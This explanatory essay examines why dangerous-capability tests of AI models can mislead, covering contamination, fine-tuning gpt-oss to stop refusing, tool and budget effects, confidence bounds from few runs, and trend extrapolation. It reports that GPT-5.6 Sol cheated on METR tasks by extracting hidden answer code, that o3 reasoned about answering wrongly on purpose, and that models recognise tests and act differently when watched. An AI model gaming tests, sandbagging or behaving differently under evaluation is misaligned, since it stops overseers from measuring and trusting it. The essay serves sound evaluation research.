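A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in research on whether models can recognise that they are taking a test. A model that identifies a well-known set of questions as a test may be remembering it from training. Testers can look for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. They can also keep the questions private, as Scale did with DualChem.

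A test of dangerous knowledge may also mostly measure general ability. The research institute Ai2 tested models on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and gave higher scores to models that knew less. The score had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, so models that reasoned better usually knew more of the dangerous material. Its correlation with safety was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. WMDP may still be a good measure of hazardous knowledge, since better reasoning may well make a model more dangerous. But the score adds little to what testers already know from general tests, and a good score is not evidence of safe behaviour.

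Good scores on several tests may provide little more evidence than a good score on one. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied eight tests of how safely models behave, using results from 192 models. They point out that such tests duplicate one another and that their scores are closely correlated.

A test question can leave out part of the real task. A troubleshooting question, for example, already contains a competent description of the experiment and what went wrong, which a novice might not be able to give. Testers can check for this by having novices answer the questions with a model's help. When researchers at Scale AI did this with the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28 percent, far below what the latest models scored on their own.

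Comparisons with experts can go wrong in the same way. Liu and colleagues had their biologists solve the DNA design tasks by writing code, although most would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. The biologists needed at least two years' experience with Python, but several of their submissions still contained coding errors. Some of the models' lead over the experts may therefore come from better programming.

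A model can also pass tests of every step without being able to do the whole job. SecureBio's ABLE is a group of nine tasks that follow the process of redesigning a protein. In the last task, the model receives results for eight finished designs and picks the best three, so it can do well without having designed anything. If a model succeeded at each of nine steps 90 percent of the time, and any mistake ruined the job, it would finish only 39 percent of the time. A model that noticed and fixed its mistakes would do better, but testers can find out whether a model does this only by making it do the steps in sequence. *ABC-Bench* covers only some of the steps on its path. In chemistry, *Crucible* (2026) reports that earlier tests each covered a single stage of the work, and introduces a set of tasks that runs from designing a molecule to analysing the results.

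Uuk and colleagues found the same gap in research on whether models can copy themselves to other computers and keep running. One study concluded that models could do this, while another tested the component skills and concluded that models fell short. Neither showed a model getting through a realistic series of obstacles without human help.

That comparison was part of a wider review of the evidence on loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a model's behaviour. The team examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including deception and resistance to shutdown. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 cases to rate. Three authors independently rated each case for construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure.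 The possible ratings were reasonable, needing caution and insufficient, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

Seven of the 25 cases had reasonable construct validity, one had reasonable content validity, and none had reasonable external validity. Most of the other ratings were cautionary, and only four of the 75 ratings were "insufficient". A common problem was that the tests were artificial. One study of resistance to shutdown put models in a crisis where they could keep pursuing their goal only by doing something harmful. A model that chose the harmful act may have been trying to preserve itself, or just solving the problem it was given.

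The team rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The ratings depend on judgement. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "highly implausible" under stricter grading and "weakly plausible" under more generous grading. The team chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and the studies covered only models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties, because a sufficiently realistic test would be irresponsible to run.

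## Drawing out the model's full ability

Even a realistic stand-in task shows only what a model did under the conditions the testers set. A model that fails may only have lacked a tool, more time or a clear instruction. A test therefore gives a *lower bound* on ability, provided the model didn't cheat. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone could get it to do.

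A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs an upper bound on what the model can do, so it has to argue that its testers tried at least as hard as later users will. This is easier for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and retrain it in private for as long as they like, so the testers have to match that effort too.

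### Trying as hard as an attacker

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when preparing to release an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model can do once someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

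The researchers first trained gpt-oss not to refuse. This took little adjustment and brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, without harming the model's general ability. On a set of questions about planning a biological attack, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with all the biology training beat the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. Training the model not to refuse made no difference on hacking tasks, because gpt-oss had never refused them.

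Outside testers usually depend on the developer to supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final version. Without a version that doesn't refuse, testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge, as shown by the gap between the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6.

Further training on the subject costs much more because it needs specialists to collect material and a great deal of computing. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. For biology, they used existing question sets and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes inserted by another model. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still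 fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, the skill the team had specifically targeted.

The hacking version was trained on 264 competition challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it got through none of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches or struggled with its tools, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

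The fine-tuned models did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

This is better evidence of incapability than a test of the released version, because few attackers could have matched OpenAI's training methods at the time. But Wallace and colleagues accepted that they might not have found the model's limit. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had removed before training. This may not matter much, since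 o4-mini did about equally well on biology tests without the same cuts to its training data. The more lasting problem is that training methods and tools keep improving after a release, and nobody can recall the weights.

### Tools, budgets and repeated attempts

Tools can matter as much as training. Web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology results. It barely helped in hacking, where the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases and browsing produced useful information only 4 percent of the time. A test without a browser would have missed much of the model's ability in biology but almost none in hacking. Adding a browser also takes work. A model with internet access can look up the answers, so the team had to compile a list of websites with solutions to the challenges and block them.

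In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed published examples of tests that had gone wrong and found that supplying missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10 percent. The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its instructions and connects it to its tools, can also cause problems. For instance, a capable model may fail if the scaffold's instructions conflict with those of the test.

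The computing budget for each attempt limits how long a model can reason and how many steps it can take. Kirgis and colleagues cite cyber tests in which performance rose log-linearly with the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Suppose a model completes 20 percent of tasks with a budget of $10 per task and gains 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase. It would complete 35 percent at $100 and 50 percent at $1,000. A tester who stopped at $10 would miss more than half of the tasks an attacker could complete with the model by spending $1,000 on each, and could not tell from the results where the improvement ends.

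More computation doesn't always help, though. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer biology questions and took the most popular answer, the score didn't improve. On hacking tasks, having the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly.

Attackers can also try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5 percent success rate would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges.

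Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the threat model. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could run that many unnoticed, while hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably attract attention. In biology, a user has to recognise which of many answers is right, and a wrong choice may waste weeks of laboratory work. Testers should allow as many attempts as the attacker they have in mind could realistically make.

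Outside testers may struggle to match that attacker's effort. They may have only days or weeks with a model, and developers sometimes restrict how they work. While AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full text of Astra's reasoning. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The result of a trial with volunteers also depends on how well they use the model.

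### When a model cheats

Two testers with identical runs can report very different abilities if they disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

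GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

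| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

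Counting cheating runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most defensible of the three as a lower bound because it counts only honest successes. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

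How much the cheating matters also depends on which harm testers are worried about. Stealing an answer is poor evidence that a model could do months of research unaided, but finding an unintended way to hidden files is close to the skill testers look for when assessing the risk of computer intrusion.

### Reading the transcripts

METR could separate the cheating from the honest work only because it examined how the model had reached its answers. A transcript, or log, records the model's instructions, reasoning and actions, along with any error messages and the final score. A pass/fail result leaves out nearly all of this. An attempt that ran out of time one step from the end gets the same result as one that never got started, although the first is much more worrying.

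Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's test score without this kind of analysis. They describe models that scored too high because they found the answers in online blogs or copied a fix from a project's later history. Other models scored too low because of marking mistakes. For example, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16 percent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores were also too low when models refused tasks or stopped working on them without explanation, because both counted as failures.

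The team demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service with simulated customers. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those on which stronger models did relatively worse, because a stronger model should rarely be at a disadvantage. They used AI models to check whether the marking was fair and then reviewed each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking.

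The team measured how often a model succeeded at a task in all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average across 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The two averages imply that the models passed fewer than 2 percent of the flawed tasks, so dropping those tasks was almost bound to double the score. The increase doesn't prove that the models would have passed repaired versions. The search also started from tasks that models failed, so it was more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Still, anyone who had used the original score to show that a model was incapable would have been relying partly on tasks with no fair answer.

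Reading transcripts is expensive, so testers often leave much of it to other AI models, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and they recommend checking a sample of the AI's judgements against human ones. In a dangerous-capability test, the failures deserve particular attention. A model that lacks essential knowledge may be some way from being dangerous, but one that failed because of a time limit could succeed as soon as someone raises the limit.

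### Models that recognise a test

More effort and closer reading may not be enough if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses this as a limit on the company's tests of model behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that recognition of tests increases with each generation of models and can make bad behaviour look rarer or more common than it is. More capable models notice made-up data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

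OpenAI drew on *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published a month earlier, which compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, their reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases in real use.

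The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample.

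A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed. Because the line mentions behaviour, the model may have inferred the purpose of the test as well as its existence. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single artificial task.

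Testers can't rely on models to say when they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests slightly less often but disclosed this in 11 percent. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of recognition inside the model as well as in its text. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of the model's transcripts from behavioural audits scored high for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that recognising the test affected a choice the model made. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour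 changed, or in which direction.

Most of this research is about what models choose to do, so we have to infer what they can do. For example, a model that misreads the purpose of a biology test might hold back knowledge that it would give a real user. There is some direct evidence of deliberate underperformance. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3, expecting a penalty for doing too well at physics, reasoned that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". One example doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that a model that gives a wrong answer may know the right one.

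This matters much more for ruling out a dangerous ability than for confirming one. A model can't pass a hard test by holding back, so passing without cheating is still good evidence of ability. If the model fails, the developer also has to argue that it was trying. A developer that wrongly concludes that the model was trying may release a dangerous model without the safeguards or monitoring it needs.

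More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes one method, in which the new model continues real conversations with personal details removed. These tests can still look artificial if the simulated tools respond inconsistently, as OpenAI acknowledged in December. They are also better at finding everyday misbehaviour than rare dangerous skills, since few ordinary conversations call for those skills.

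METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because testers would probably have noticed worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before release could not settle the matter, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's systems. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, which left some margin for error. Even with that margin, METR said it was uncertain, though it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

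## Extrapolating from few runs and weaker models

Even when a model has every tool an attacker would have and is trying its best, testers may watch it attempt a hard task only ten times, while its users could make thousands of attempts after release. The developer will probably be training a stronger model by then, and will want to know what today's results suggest about that one. Testers therefore have to extrapolate from a few attempts to thousands, and from the current model to the stronger one. Both calculations need assumptions that don't always hold.

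### What ten failures rule out

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen *n* failures and no successes can ask how high *p* could be before such a result became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

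*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. The bound falls to 3 percent after 100 failures and 1 percent after 300. Beyond about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

The bound means that if the true rate were above 26 percent, ten straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate could be far lower, and it may well be zero.

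Ten runs per task is normal, and AISI ran most tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that many times for each model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, averages five runs for the harder hacking challenges. If a model fails all five runs of a challenge, its true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent.

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, 100 test runs will probably show no successes, since the chance of that is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. If users make 10,000 attempts after release, they should expect about ten successes, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

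To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, testers would need almost 3,000 failures. At $168 a run, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes against the Zero Energy network, those runs would cost about $500,000. At the same price, an attacker with a 1-in-1,000 chance per run would spend about $168,000 per success. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a state could, assuming nobody noticed the failed attempts.

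### Questions that overlap

The formula applies to independent attempts, but test questions are rarely independent. If ten questions all depend on the same laboratory technique, a model that doesn't know the technique will probably get all ten wrong, and testers will learn little more from ten failures than from one.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 55 independent questions. If a model got all 300 wrong, the upper bound on its success rate would be roughly 5 percent, instead of the 1 percent it would be if the questions were independent. With a correlation of 1, each group would count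 as a single question and the bound would be close to 10 percent.

Running a model 100 times on one task reveals a lot about its performance on that task but little about its performance on others. AISI has published a statistical framework, HiBayES, for nested results like these, where runs are grouped by task. To estimate uncertainty in its cyber results, AISI resamples both the runs and the tasks 1,000 times to see how much the answer depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

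### Forecasting rare cases

Developers can't run enough tests to see every rare failure of a chatbot that answers billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict rare failures from a small sample. For example, if 100 attempts to get round a model's refusals had failed, they wanted to predict whether any of 10,000 attempts would work.

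A model's answers to the same query can vary. A query that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 is more worrying than one it refuses every time, but a test that runs each query once will usually record both as safe. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, which is how often it produces the unwanted behaviour, and then looked only at the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

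The forecast uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries at or above a given score should fall roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

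For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries cuts the remaining number by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then work about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60, even though an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no successes.

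Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The models were older versions of Claude.

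The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. In many of these cases the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average error in probability was below 0.02. Still, a developer using the method on a new model wouldn't know whether its forecast was one of the bad ones.

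The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment. The team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers change their approach when something fails. Jones and colleagues also tested jumps of at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a jump of six. They think the line would extend that far, but nobody has checked. Because the line depends on ten queries, an unlucky sample can also change its slope.

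This approach is also difficult to use for hacking or laboratory tasks because it requires a probability for each query. In the experiment with full answers, the team sampled up to 500 responses per query to estimate that probability. That is feasible for short answers, but GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours.

### Ten runs against a simulated network

For long tasks, testers therefore have to work with a handful of runs. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, shows how little testers can conclude from so few. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The network is weakly defended and has a planted way in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version finished in 6 of 10, according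 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

The table gives these results and later ones, with 95 percent confidence intervals that allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

| Network | Model | Reported | Runs completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
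| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The increase from 3 successes in ten runs to 6 in ten could easily be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the nine successes would be divided at random between the two sets of runs, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

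The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. A developer that keeps training a model after testing ends may therefore release a more capable version than the one tested.

Even Mythos Preview's being the first model to finish could have been partly luck. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, finished none of its 10 runs, and a gap of at least three successes would arise by chance about 21 percent of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because it also counts progress in failed runs. AISI reports an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. But steps within a run are not independent, since a model that gets stuck at step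 17 never attempts step 18.

The December results are much clearer. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if it made only three attempts, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would have only a 1 in 455 chance of splitting from it so completely, so a few runs are enough to show a difference this large.

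The two newer models can no longer be told apart by success rate, but they differ in speed and cost. Help Net Security reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, according to Thesis9, AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

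However, all 12 runs were against the same network. The misconfigured router helped the models in every run, so more runs would not have corrected for it. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The interval of 74 to 100 percent therefore describes GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate against this set-up. Even a hundred runs on Zero Energy wouldn't show how often it would succeed against other companies.

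Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He based this partly on the security practices his organisation commonly sees, information the simulation could not provide.

### Why complete failure can be misleading

The Last Ones also shows why it is risky to judge the next model by how often the current one finishes. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time would finish only 3 percent of its runs, and testers who ran it ten times would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing no success. Raising its reliability per step to just over 96 percent would bring the completion rate to 30 percent, and raising it to a little over 98 percent would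 bring the rate to 60 percent.

Real steps differ in difficulty and models can recover from mistakes, so these figures are only a guide. But they show how steady improvement can look like a sudden jump when a test only records whether a model finished. Developers who want warning need a measurement that starts to change earlier.

A precursor test should have a score that triggers further tests or stronger safeguards. This works only if models acquire the precursor ability before the dangerous one, and if scores on the precursor test predict scores on tests of the dangerous ability.

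Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare attempt to check whether precursor tests predict a dangerous ability. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had built a set of precursor tests in May 2024. In December it released tests of the ability it was worried about, scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of a model's developers or users. It then ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, at three levels of difficulty.

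If the precursors gave reliable warning, Apollo should have been able to find a pair of thresholds such that models below the first on the precursors never exceeded the second on the later tests. For example, no model that scored under 0.3 on the precursors would score above 0.1 on the later tests. Apollo tried 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because they were almost trivially true, such as those that counted a miss only when a model scored above 0.85 on the later tests. For many of the more useful pairs, some models exceeded the second threshold without reaching the first.

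Apollo Research also fitted a straight line to predict the later scores from the precursor scores, but the fit was poor. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful. The hard versions were useless or misleading, because many models scored zero on them and still did better on the later tests. In hindsight, Apollo thought each hard version depended on one unexpected insight that even very capable models could miss.

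The precursor scores were also more strongly correlated with a general measure of models' intelligence (0.816) than the later scores were (0.412, not statistically significant). With 22 models, a correlation of 0.412 has a 95 percent interval from about zero to 0.7, so the true correlation may be weak or fairly strong. Running each test 100 times doesn't narrow this interval much, because it makes each model's score more precise without adding any models.

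Apollo called this a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warned against broad conclusions. The later tests also partly measured whether models were willing to scheme, which a test of ability would probably not predict. A precursor test for a hacking skill might do better, since willingness matters less there. But Apollo designed both sets of tests and could choose the best thresholds after seeing the results, and the early tests still failed to give a reliable warning. A developer setting a threshold in advance has neither advantage. Apollo recommended testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

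### Trend lines and safety margins

Testers can also measure the same ability in successive models and extrapolate the trend. AISI does this for hacking with a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. METR's similar measure uses 50 percent. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In its report the following month, AISI called eight months an upper bound and warned against treating the report as a forecast. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Part of the change may come from the choice of starting date. The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, while the chart in the December report goes back to early 2023.

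Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take over three years at the November rate and nearly two at the February rate. But less than eight months after Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing every AISI task that would take experts more than eight hours.

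AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The past results therefore agreed with one another, but the next model might not follow the same trend. A narrow range like this can easily make a developer too confident in predictions from the trend.

Developers can allow for such misses with a *safety margin*, acting at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover the growth expected before the next round of tests and any ability the current tests failed to draw out. Its size depends heavily on the growth trend. Suppose a developer needs eight months to build new safeguards and wants them in place before a model can do 40-hour hacking tasks.

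| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Horizon at which to start work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 times | 20 hours |
| 4.7 months | 3.3 times | 12 hours |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 6.3 times | 6 hours |

A developer that relied on the November estimate would start work on the safeguards when the horizon reached 20 hours. If the horizon were really doubling every 4.7 months, it would reach 40 hours before the safeguards were finished.

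A similar calculation applies to open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model best at hacking, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. Haigh, quoted in Help Net Security, forecasts that open models will probably hack about as well as the Astra models during 2027. The forecast depends on the gap staying about the same, but it has recently been shrinking.

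### When the tasks run out

A trend line needs tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much computing the model could use.

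The calculation for zero successes also works in reverse here. If each task counts as one observation, six successes out of six are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 0.05^(1/6), or 61 percent, on tasks of that kind. Establishing 80 percent reliability would take 14 tasks without a failure. The results also don't set an upper limit on the horizon, because they include no failures to show where the model would begin to fail.

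AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, far below the 100 million it allows on its simulated networks. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. AISI also reported in the summer of 2026 that the choice of limit affects how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

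METR's measure reached the same point in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating made the next measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol, even less certain. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks at 80 percent reliability, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. These figures are close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which is some reassurance that the fast growth is real. But the two organisations test many of the same models, so their results are not independent, and both run short of tasks at about the same length.

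Zero Energy was meant to be hard enough to measure further progress, but models beat it sooner than AISI had predicted. Thesis9 reports that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, so its expectations have mostly been too low. This may be partly because AISI spent five months building the network. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the models available when a five-month build ends will have about twice the time horizon of those available when it began.

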